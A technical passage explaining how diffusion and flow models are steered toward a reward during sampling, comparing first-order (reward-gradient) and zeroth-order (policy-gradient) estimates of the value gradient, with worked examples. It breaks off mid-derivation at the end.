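# Steering diffusion models toward a reward during sampling: first-order and zeroth-order estimates of the value gradient

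## Diffusion sampling, rewards and the value function

A diffusion model turns random noise into data, such as an image or a protein structure, through many small denoising steps. Users often want samples with a particular property, such as an image that follows its prompt closely or a molecule that binds tightly to one protein. If they can express that property as a reward, a function that takes a finished sample and returns a number, they can steer the model toward high rewards by adding a small correction to each denoising step, without changing the network.

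The best possible correction has an exact formula that uses the gradient of a value function, which predicts the eventual reward from a partially denoised sample. That gradient is infeasible to compute for realistic models, so practical methods estimate it, some from gradients of the reward and others from reward scores alone.

### From noise to data

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling clean data. Take a clean sample $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

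$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \varepsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the state is clean data and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise, so sampling runs from $t = 1$ down to $t = 0$. Many papers use the opposite convention. In the simplest scheme, $a_t = 1 - t$ and $b_t = t$. We use $p$ for the distribution of clean samples and $p_t$ for the distribution of noisy states at time $t$.

Many clean samples $x_0$ could have produced the same noisy state $x_t$. Their distribution, $p(x_0 \mid x_t)$, is the posterior. It is nearly as broad as the data distribution at high noise and shrinks almost to a point near $t = 0$.

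The network learns to predict $x_0$ from $x_t$ under a squared-error loss. The prediction that minimises this loss is the posterior mean, $\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, called the denoised estimate. Computing it takes one network evaluation. Because the estimate is an average rather than a sample, if a noisy state could still turn into either of two faces, the estimate blends the two and may look like neither.

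The same network supplies the score, $s_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which points in the direction in which noisy states become more probable. Tweedie's formula, to which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a central role, converts the score into the denoised estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + b_t^2\, s_t(x_t)}{a_t}$$

*Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (2026) derives the formula in a few steps. For a fixed clean sample $x_0$, $x_t$ is Gaussian around $a_t x_0$, so the gradient of its log density is $(a_t x_0 - x_t)/b_t^2$. The score is the posterior average of these gradients, so it has the same form with $\hat{x}_0$ in place of $x_0$. Rearranging gives the formula.

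To generate, the sampler draws pure noise and then moves down a grid of times $t_N = 1 > \dots > t_0 = 0$. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, write one reverse step in a form that covers the common samplers:

$$x_{t_{i-1}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\kappa\, x_{t_i} + \Omega\, s_{t_i}(x_{t_i}),\ \sigma^2 I\big)$$

The factor $\kappa = a_{t_{i-1}}/a_{t_i}$ rescales the state, $\Omega$ sets how far the step follows the score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. The noise schedule and the choice of sampler fix all three in advance. The update holds the score constant during each step, so it is accurate only when steps are small. If the sampler reverses the noising process exactly, $\Omega$ and $\sigma^2$ are approximately equal for small steps. A deterministic sampler has $\sigma = 0$.

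The same description applies to flow models. Their networks output a velocity, the direction and speed at which the state should move, and with Gaussian noise that velocity is a weighted sum of $x_t$ and the score. In the scheme with $a_t = 1 - t$ and $b_t = t$, the velocity equals $(x_t - \hat{x}_0)/t$, so we can also compute the denoised estimate from a flow model's output.

### The target of steering

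Maximising the reward outright would be a poor aim. A reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and an unconstrained search can find things that score well and resemble nothing in the data. The usual objective therefore sets reward against distance from the pretrained model:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log (q(x)/p(x))]$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, it grows as $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little, and it is infinite if $q$ puts probability where $p$ has none. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between reward and divergence.

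The solution is the reward-tilted distribution,

$$p^\star(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e^{r(x)/\alpha}\big]$$

and Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, state as a lemma that it is the only one. To see why, take the logarithm of the tilt, solve for $r$, and substitute it into the objective:

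$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^\star)$$

The term $\alpha \log Z$ does not depend on $q$. The other term is never positive and is zero only at $q = p^\star$. A large $\alpha$ leaves the model nearly unchanged, while a small $\alpha$ concentrates it on the highest-reward samples it can produce.

The solution depends on the choice of KL to measure distance from the pretrained model. Moitra and colleagues compare KL with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. In their example, the data form two equal clusters on a line, centred at −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. The KL tilt mainly reweights the clusters, and a short calculation gives the right-hand one about 89% of the probability. The Wasserstein solution instead moves every sample $y$ to $1 + y/2$, so the left-hand cluster lands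 around 0, where the pretrained model almost never produces samples. KL is the better match if the purpose of staying close to the model is to keep samples realistic, and nearly all the work on value guidance uses it.

### The value function and the ideal correction

The tilt concerns finished samples, but a sampler has to act on noisy ones. A value function bridges the gap by attaching a predicted reward to each noisy state. There are two versions:

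$$V_t^{\text{hard}}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t], \qquad V_t(x_t) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\big]$$

The hard value is the expected reward if steering stopped now and the pretrained model finished the sample alone. The soft value has the form $\alpha \log Z$ with the posterior in place of $p$, so by the identity above it is the best trade-off between reward and divergence still attainable from $x_t$. It is never lower than the hard value. When $\alpha$ is large compared with the spread of rewards, it exceeds the hard value by roughly the posterior variance of the reward divided by $2\alpha$.

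Papers define the hard value differently. Lee and colleagues define it as an average over the steered process rather than the pretrained one. They also point out that many fine-tuning methods follow a hard-value gradient and add a KL penalty separately, which is close to following the soft value but not identical.

The soft value is the one that steers exactly. Add noise to the tilted distribution in the same way as to ordinary data:

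$$p_t^\star(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\int p(x_0)\, e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\big] = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z}\, e^{V_t(x_t)/\alpha}$$

The middle step is Bayes' rule, $p(x_0)\,p(x_t \mid x_0) = p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant $Z$:

$$s_t^\star(x_t) = s_t(x_t) + \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla V_t(x_t)$$

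A diffusion sampler needs only scores, so replacing $s_t$ with $s_t^\star$ makes the same procedure generate from the tilted distribution, up to the error of taking finite steps. The term this adds to the score, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t$, is the ideal value guidance. The mean of a reverse step becomes $\kappa x_t + \Omega\,(s_t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t)$.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, reach the same correction one step at a time. The soft value obeys a recursion, the soft Bellman equation:

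$$e^{V_{t_i}(x_{t_i})/\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V_{t_{i-1}}(x_{t_{i-1}})/\alpha} \mid x_{t_i}\big]$$

The optimal step multiplies the pretrained model's distribution over next states by $e^{V_{t_{i-1}}/\alpha}$. The result is not Gaussian in general. But over a small step the value is nearly linear in the state, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only shifts its mean, here by $\sigma^2 \nabla V/\alpha$. Since $\Omega \approx \sigma^2$ for such a step, the two derivations agree.

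Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, was the first case. Its reward is the log-probability $\log p(y \mid x)$ that a classifier assigns to a target class $y$, with $\alpha = 1$. The tilted distribution is then $p(x \mid y)$ by Bayes' rule, and the soft value is $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, which a classifier trained on noisy images can approximate.

The construction has an older name in probability theory, the Doob h-transform. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) define the h-function as $h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t = x]$, writing $\lambda$ for $1/\alpha$. So $h_t = e^{V_t/\alpha}$, and $\nabla \log h_t$ is the ideal value guidance. The transform reweights whole sampling paths by the reward at their end. If the starting noise partly determines the finished sample, the starting distribution must also be tilted toward noise that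 leads to high rewards, as Uehara and colleagues note. Dandapanthula and Boffi avoid this with a "memoryless" schedule, which injects enough noise during sampling to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. The value at $t = 1$ is then the same everywhere, so sampling can start from ordinary Gaussian noise.

### A two-point example

Suppose the clean data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the reward is $r(x) = x^3$, the temperature is $\alpha = 1$, and $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$. The tilt multiplies the probability of +1 by $e$ and that of −1 by $e^{-1}$, so the probability of +1 is $e/(e + e^{-1}) \approx 0.88$ after normalising.

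The tilt scores higher on the objective than either extreme. Its expected reward is 0.76 and its KL penalty is 0.33, which gives 0.43. Always producing +1 would raise the reward to 1, but the KL penalty would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, leaving 0.31. The unmodified model scores 0.

Halfway through sampling, at $t = 0.5$, the posterior has only two outcomes, +1 and −1, and its mean is $\hat{x}_0 = \tanh(2x_t)$. The reward equals $x_0$ at both outcomes, so the hard value is also $\tanh(2x_t)$. The soft value is $\log(\cosh 1 + \tanh(2x_t)\sinh 1)$. At $x_t = 0$, the gradient of the hard value is 2 and that of the soft value is $2\tanh(1)$, about 1.52.

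| Noisy state at t = 0.5 | Denoised estimate | Hard value gradient | Soft value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.96 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The hard gradient is symmetric, but the soft gradient is nearly three times as large as the hard one when the state is heading for the low-reward outcome, and less than half as large when the state is already heading for +1. A sampler that used the hard gradient at this temperature would therefore push too little in the first case and too much in the second, and it would not be guaranteed to end at 0.88.

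At $x_t = 0$ the score is zero by symmetry, so the two outcomes are equally likely under the pretrained model and all of the drift comes from the guidance. For a step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.45$ with a sampler that reverses the noising, $\kappa = 1.1$ and $\Omega = \sigma^2 = 0.1$ to first order. The guided mean is then $0.1 \times 1.52 \approx 0.15$, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A single correction is smaller than the noise, and steering works by accumulating many corrections.

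### Why the exact correction is out of reach

With two possible outcomes, the average inside the soft value is a sum of two terms, but for an image model it runs over every image that could still emerge from the current state. The network's one-step output gives only the mean of the posterior over these images, and for a general reward the mean does not determine the average of $e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}$. Drawing a sample from the posterior ordinarily requires running the rest of the sampling process. The average is harder to estimate at low temperature, because the exponential can let a few rare, high-reward images dominate it, and a modest number of samples will probably miss them. The sampler must also recompute the gradient of the soft value at every step.

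Better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty in general. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove that sampling from the tilt is computationally intractable even for some very simple rewards. Their proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether the integers in a list $w$ can be given plus and minus signs so that they sum to zero. Suppose the pretrained model generates all sign patterns $x$ with equal probability, which makes its score easy to compute, and the reward is a large negative multiple of $(w \cdot x)^2$. If any pattern gives a sum of zero, such patterns together have at least 200/201 of the tilted probability. A fast sampler for the tilt, even a moderately inaccurate one, would therefore solve the integer problem quickly, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely to be possible. The proof needs enormous coefficients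 in the reward, so it doesn't rule out a method whose running time grows with their size. It also concerns the worst case, and rewards used in practice may be easier, but this can't be assumed when designing a general-purpose method.

Linear rewards are a genuine exception. For $r(x) = \alpha\, v \cdot x$, Moitra and colleagues give the steered score in closed form, which in the present notation is

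$$s_t^\star(x_t) = \frac{v}{a_t} + s_t\Big(x_t + \frac{b_t^2}{a_t}\, v\Big)$$

This takes one network call at a shifted state and no averaging over outcomes. The two-point example qualifies because $x^3 = x$ when $x$ is +1 or −1. At $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = 0$, the formula gives $2 + s_t(0.5) = 2 - 0.48 = 1.52$, which matches the soft gradient. This shortcut doesn't work for preference models, docking simulations and most other rewards of practical interest.

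### Steering and fine-tuning

Steering during sampling is one of two ways to target the tilted distribution. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights so that its own output favours high rewards. Sampling from a fine-tuned model takes no extra compute, but the training takes a lot and must be repeated for each new reward. Steering needs no such training and can use a new reward immediately, but each sample takes more compute. Uehara and colleagues suggest steering a model that has already been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning may not fully optimize the reward.

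The distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because some of the most careful comparisons of estimators come from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues show that a broad class of fine-tuning methods amounts to training the score network toward the pretrained score plus an estimate of value guidance. Steered sampling requires estimating essentially the same quantity, so an estimator that is biased at high noise should be biased there in both settings. Random error carries over less directly, because training can average it out over thousands of updates, whereas a steered sampler has only the remaining steps of a single trajectory.

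## How reward gradients and reward scores estimate the same quantity

Value guidance is the gradient of an average over the finished samples that the current state could still lead to. There is no formula for this average, but the sampler can draw some of those samples and score them. It can then estimate the gradient by averaging either gradients of the reward or reward scores multiplied by noise. For a smooth reward, both estimates converge to the same gradient.

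### Two ways to differentiate an average

In a single noisy step, the sampler moves to $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the step and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and a function $h$ scores the result. The average score is $F(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)]$. We want $\nabla F(\mu)$, the direction in which to shift the mean.

The distribution of the noise does not depend on $\mu$, so the derivative can move inside the expectation:

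$$\nabla F(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)]$$

This is the first-order estimator, also called the reparameterisation gradient or the pathwise derivative. It averages the gradient of $h$ over the points produced by random draws of noise.

The zeroth-order estimator leaves $h$ alone and differentiates the Gaussian density instead. Shifting $\mu$ doesn't change the score of any particular $x$, only how likely the sampler is to land there. The density changes at the rate

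$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu, \sigma^2 I) = \mathcal{N}(x; \mu, \sigma^2 I)\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

and $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$ is just $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Multiplying by $h$ and integrating gives

$$\nabla F(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon]$$

Equating the two expressions gives Stein's identity, named after the statistician Charles Stein. For a smooth function $g$ of Gaussian noise,

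$$\mathbb{E}[g(\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla g(\varepsilon)]$$

Here $g(\varepsilon) = h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)$, whose gradient with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $\sigma \nabla h$, hence the division by $\sigma$. Integration by parts also proves the identity directly. In one dimension the Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\varphi(\varepsilon)$, so $\int g\,\varepsilon\,\varphi = -\int g\,\varphi' = \int g'\varphi$. The boundary terms vanish as long as $g$ does not grow too fast.

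Suppose $x = 1 + 0.5\varepsilon$ and the reward is $r(x) = x^2$. The average reward is $\mu^2 + 0.25$, so its true gradient at $\mu = 1$ is 2. Three possible draws look like this:

| Noise ε | Sample x | Reward x² | First-order term, 2x | Zeroth-order term, x²ε/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.5 |

The first-order term averages $2 + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 2$ over all possible noise. The zeroth-order term expands to $2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2 + 0.5\varepsilon^3$. Its mean is also 2, because the odd powers average to zero and $\varepsilon^2$ averages to 1. Its individual values vary more than those of the first-order term, as is usual for estimates that don't use gradients.

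A constant reward would contribute nothing on average, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. We can therefore subtract any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the draw, and $\mathbb{E}[(h - b)\varepsilon]$ stays the same. Another common variant scores two opposite perturbations and uses half their difference:

$$\frac{h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon) - h(\mu - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\, \varepsilon$$

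With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the example, this gives $(2.25 - 0.25)/1 = 2$.

The same formula also works with noise added separately from the sampler's own. *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2026) steers with a black-box reward by adding noise to the current state, scoring the perturbed copies and applying the formula. This gives the gradient of a blurred copy of the reward, and the blur shrinks to zero by the end of sampling. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) uses opposite perturbations as a drop-in replacement for reward gradients during fine-tuning. This was less efficient than exact gradients where those were available, but it reached higher rewards than a policy-gradient baseline in the same running time.

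### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning arrived at the zeroth-order formula by its own route. An agent there chooses actions at random from a distribution, its policy, and later receives a reward. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, estimates how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ from

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{action})\big]$$

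REINFORCE makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so the REINFORCE formula becomes the zeroth-order estimator above.

A stochastic diffusion sampler already fits this description. The agent observes the noisy state, takes a Gaussian action at each denoising step, and receives the reward once the sample is finished.

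### Rewards that jump

The gradient form of Stein's identity assumes that $h$ has no jumps. It fails, for example, when the reward is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x = \mu + 0.5\varepsilon$. Raising the mean $\mu$ makes a positive $x$ more likely. The average reward is $\Phi(\mu/0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution, and its slope at $\mu = 0$ is $0.399/0.5 \approx 0.80$.

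The zeroth-order estimator recovers this value. Only positive draws contribute, so it converges to $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}(\varepsilon > 0)]/0.5 = 0.399/0.5$. The first-order estimator returns 0 however many draws it averages, because the reward is flat on both sides of the jump and a random draw never lands exactly on it.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use the same step function to show how reward gradients can mislead in robotics, where contact between objects creates jumps. They prove that the zeroth-order estimator is unbiased under Gaussian noise even when the dynamics and the cost are discontinuous, provided that neither grows too fast. Their guarantee for the first-order estimator also requires dynamics without jumps and a continuously differentiable cost, although a kink like the one in $|x|$ is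 harmless in the one-step setting because the function does not jump there. The failure is also hard to notice because every first-order draw in the step example equals 0, so the estimates show no scatter and look precise.

Smoothing the jump a little does not help much. If a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 replaces the jump, the first-order estimator becomes unbiased. A draw has about a 0.8% chance of landing on the ramp, where the gradient is 100, so the estimator's mean is 0.80, which is correct. But a batch of 16 draws misses the ramp 88% of the time and returns 0, while a batch with one hit returns 6.25, nearly eight times too much. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" because the estimator is unbiased in theory but looks biased at any practical sample size.

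This problem also undermines the obvious way of combining the two estimators, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that in practice the variances have to be estimated from the same small batch as the gradients. If that batch misses the ramp, the first-order variance is zero, so the first-order estimate gets all the weight even though it is wrong. They propose checking whether the reward varies more across the batch than its gradients can account for, and using the zeroth-order estimator if it does. Yet on standard robot-control tasks they got strong results from inverse-variance weighting at each time step without this check. Hidden jumps may therefore matter less in practice than the step function suggests, at least in robotics. For diffusion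 models, Lee and colleagues suggest mixing the estimators when the reward is differentiable, but they did not test it.

For steering, the choice of estimator depends first on what kind of reward it is:

| Reward | First-order estimator | Zeroth-order estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth neural network with accessible weights, such as an aesthetic or preference model | Works | Works |
| Continuous but very steep, such as a sharp sigmoid around a threshold | Unbiased, but unreliable with few draws | Works |
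| Pass/fail test or count, such as whether an image contains the right number of objects | Fails, since the gradient is zero almost everywhere | Works |
| Reward scores only, such as an external simulator or a human rating | Unavailable | Works |

"Works" in the last column means that the estimate is right on average, but a few draws may not be enough. For example, when nearly every sample fails a pass/fail reward, the samples give the zeroth-order estimator almost no information.

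### From one step to value guidance

So far $h$ has been any function of the next state. For value guidance it should be the value of that state, and Lee and colleagues derive the connection. The optimal distribution over next states, $p^\star$, is the pretrained Gaussian step multiplied by $e^{V_{t_{i-1}}/\alpha}$. The gradient of a log density always averages to zero under that same density. Applied to $p^\star$, this gives

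$$0 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p^\star}\big[\nabla V_{t_{i-1}}(x_{t_{i-1}})\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^\star}[x_{t_{i-1}}] - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the pretrained step. The optimal step therefore shifts the mean by $\sigma^2/\alpha$ times the average value gradient at the next state. Adding guidance $\Psi$ to the score shifts it by $\Omega\Psi$. Setting the two shifts equal gives

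$$\Psi^\star = \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, \mathbb{E}_{p^\star}\big[\nabla V_{t_{i-1}}(x_{t_{i-1}})\big]$$

This agrees with the ideal guidance $\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_{t_i}$ when steps are small and $\sigma^2/\Omega$ is close to 1, as it is for a sampler that reverses the noising process. For the usual stochastic sampler for flow models, Lee and colleagues derive $\Omega = \frac{t}{1-t}\Delta t + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$, where $\Delta t$ is the step size. The ratio $\sigma^2/\Omega$ is then exactly 1 if $\sigma^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}\Delta t$, which is the memoryless schedule. It falls to 2/3 at half that variance and to 0 for a deterministic sampler, which injects no noise for the zeroth-order formula to multiply. With less noise than the memoryless schedule, the sampler's continuations are also no longer draws from the posterior, so averaging the reward over them uses the wrong distribution.

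The formula still contains the unknown value function. Practical estimators replace it with a reward, and Lee and colleagues sort them by where they read that reward. Write $\hat{x}_{0|t}$ for the denoised estimate at time $t$. The current-state estimator reads the reward at the denoised estimate of the current state:

$$\hat\Psi^{\text{CS},1} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, A^\top \nabla r(\hat{x}_{0|t_i})$$

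The matrix $A$ maps the gradient at the denoised estimate back to the noisy state. It is either the full derivative of $\hat{x}_{0|t_i}$ with respect to $x_{t_i}$, which requires a backward pass through the network, or the identity. Computing $A$ involves no sampling, and $A$ has no zeroth-order version.

Lookahead estimators first continue sampling. From $x_{t_i}$ they draw $K$ next states, $x_{t_{i-1}}^{(k)} = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon^{(k)}$. They continue each to a later point in sampling, $t_j$ with $j < i$, and read the reward at the denoised estimate there. The first-order version averages gradients with respect to the next state, and the zeroth-order version averages reward scores times noise:

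$$\hat\Psi^{\text{LA},1}(j, K) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x_{t_{i-1}}^{(k)}}\, r\big(\hat{x}_{0|t_j}^{(k)}\big)$$

$$\hat\Psi^{\text{LA},0}(j, K) = \frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(\hat{x}_{0|t_j}^{(k)}\big)\, \varepsilon^{(k)}$$

The prefactors differ by one power of $\sigma$ because Stein's identity divides by $\sigma$. Lee and colleagues call $K$ the branching width and $j$ the lookahead depth, although a smaller $j$ means a deeper lookahead. At step 40 of a 50-step sampler that counts down to 0, $j = 39$ means evaluating the reward one step ahead, and $j = 0$ means finishing all 40 remaining steps and scoring the actual sample. For values of $j$ in between, the reward is only as accurate as the denoised estimate it scores.

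Many published fine-tuning methods turn out to be particular choices of these settings:

| Fine-tuning method | Estimator | Where it reads the reward | Width K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, VGG-Flow | First-order | Denoised estimate of the current state | None |
| SQDF, Residual ∇-DB | First-order | Denoised estimate one step ahead | 1 |
| DRaFT | First-order | Finished sample | 1 |
| REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO | Zeroth-order | Finished sample | 1 |
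| TempFlow-GRPO | Zeroth-order | Finished sample | 6 |

PPO and GRPO are widely used policy-gradient algorithms. They limit how far one update can move the model, but they use the reward in the same estimator as REINFORCE.

### When policy gradients are unbiased

Theorem 3.7 of Reward Score Matching states that the zeroth-order estimator with $j = 0$ has the right mean:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\, \varepsilon\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, \mathbb{E}_{p^\star}\big[\nabla V^{\text{hard}}_{t_{i-1}}(x_{t_{i-1}})\big]$$

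The proof applies Stein's identity to $g(\varepsilon) = V^{\text{hard}}_{t_{i-1}}(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)$, with the current state held fixed so that the next state depends only on $\varepsilon$. The identity equates the average gradient of $g$ with the average of $g(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. The reward of one finished continuation can then replace the value in this second average, because the value is by definition the average of such rewards.

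The theorem requires that the step inject Gaussian noise, that the continuation run to the end, and that the value function be differentiable. The reward need not be differentiable, because the noise in the remaining steps usually blurs its jumps. No further noise remains on the last step, but the derivation that differentiates the density still gives the gradient of the average reward, as in the step example.

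The most restrictive condition is that both sides average over the optimal process $p^\star$, which nobody can sample from at the start. During fine-tuning, rollouts come from the current version of the model, and Lee and colleagues use earlier convergence results to argue that repeated updates approach the optimum. A steered sampler would more naturally run its continuations with the pretrained model. The same proof then applies with the pretrained process in place of $p^\star$, and the estimator approximates the gradient of the pretrained model's hard value.

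These formulas also differ slightly from $\nabla V_{t_i}$ because they differentiate with respect to the next state rather than the current one. The two gradients differ by a factor of the derivative of $\mu$ with respect to $x_{t_i}$, which approaches the identity as steps shrink. In the two-point example at $x_t = 0$, a step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.45$ gives an average next-state gradient of about 1.8, compared with 2 at the current state.

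### What changes between fine-tuning and steering

Reward Score Matching is a theory of fine-tuning, so its estimators feed a training loss. Let $s_\theta$ be the score from the network being trained and $s_{\text{old}}$ the score from its previous version. The common loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_1\Big(\big\| s_\theta - (s + \gamma \hat\Psi) \big\|^2 + C_2 \big\| s_\theta - s_{\text{old}} \big\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

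The first term pulls the network toward the pretrained score $s$ plus the estimated guidance $\hat\Psi$. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance at each noise level, $C_1$ weights each noise level in the loss, and $C_2$ discourages large updates. According to Lee and colleagues, published methods differ mainly in $\hat\Psi$, and much of the remaining difference is in these coefficients. Steering skips the regression and adds $\gamma\hat\Psi$ to the score during sampling.

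REINFORCE with a KL penalty shows how the reduction works. Its reward term contributes $-r(x_0)\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$ to the gradient with respect to the step's mean. The KL penalty between two Gaussian steps of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so with weight $\alpha$ it contributes $\frac{\alpha\Omega}{\sigma^2}(s_\theta - s)$. The sum is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\Omega}{\sigma^2}\Big(s_\theta - s - \frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\, r(x_0)\, \varepsilon\Big)$$

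Up to a scale factor, this is the gradient of the squared distance between $s_\theta$ and $s + \hat\Psi^{\text{LA},0}(0, 1)$. A policy-gradient update therefore regresses $s_\theta$ onto a very noisy estimate of the guided score.

That guess targets the hard value rather than the soft value that the exact tilt requires. The separate KL penalty doesn't close the gap, because a step taken now also affects how much KL cost later steps will incur. Lee and colleagues' Appendix B.6 gives a version that accounts for this. It replaces the final reward with the reward minus all remaining KL costs,

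$$\tilde{r}_{t_i} = r(x_0) - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{t_k} \,\|\, p_{t_k}^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_{t_k}$ is the steered step and $p_{t_k}^{\text{ref}}$ the pretrained one. They leave open when the distinction matters in practice.

### Value guidance as a covariance

A steered sampler can also treat everything that remains of sampling as one random action whose outcome is the clean sample $x_0$. REINFORCE then needs the gradient of $\log p(x_0 \mid x_t)$ with respect to $x_t$. This looks hopeless, since nobody can evaluate the posterior density of an image. But Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, show that the pretrained score is enough to compute it. By Bayes' rule,

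$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_0 \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid x_0) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{a_t x_0 - x_t}{b_t^2} - s_t(x_t)$$

The troublesome term $\log p(x_0)$ has disappeared because it does not depend on $x_t$. Substituting Tweedie's formula for the score leaves $\frac{a_t}{b_t^2}(x_0 - \hat{x}_0)$. Since $x_0 - \hat{x}_0$ averages to zero over the posterior, multiplying it by the reward and averaging gives a covariance. In the scheme with $a_t = 1 - t$ and $b_t = t$,

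$$\nabla V_t^{\text{hard}}(x_t) = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}\big[x_0,\, r(x_0) \mid x_t\big]$$

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, proves this identity for $0 < t < 1$ and any data distribution with a finite second moment, as long as the reward has finite variance. The reward need not be differentiable or even continuous. Using the formula involves drawing clean samples from the posterior, scoring them, and averaging $r(x_0)(x_0 - \hat{x}_0)$. The guidance points toward the samples that score better than the rest. If the reward is a single coordinate of $x_0$, its value is the same coordinate of $\hat{x}_0$, and the identity gives the derivative of the denoised estimate as $\frac{1-t}{t^2}\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, which is the full version of the matrix $A$ in the current-state estimator.

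In the two-point example at $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = 0$, the outcomes +1 and −1 are equally likely and the reward equals $x_0$. The covariance is 1 and the prefactor is $0.5/0.25 = 2$, so the hard gradient is 2, as before.

The same example shows that the first-order estimator can fail because of the sampler, even when the reward is smooth, as $r(x) = x^3$ is. A small change in $x_t$ changes the probability of +1, but for nearly every fixed draw of the remaining noise, the finished sample stays the same. Differentiating through a perfect sampler would therefore give 0 instead of 2. A real network's sampler is continuous, so its gradients would not vanish entirely, but the sampler should resemble the steep ramp wherever a small change in the state can move a sample between well-separated modes.

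To get the soft gradient, apply the covariance identity to $e^{r/\alpha}$ and divide by its mean:

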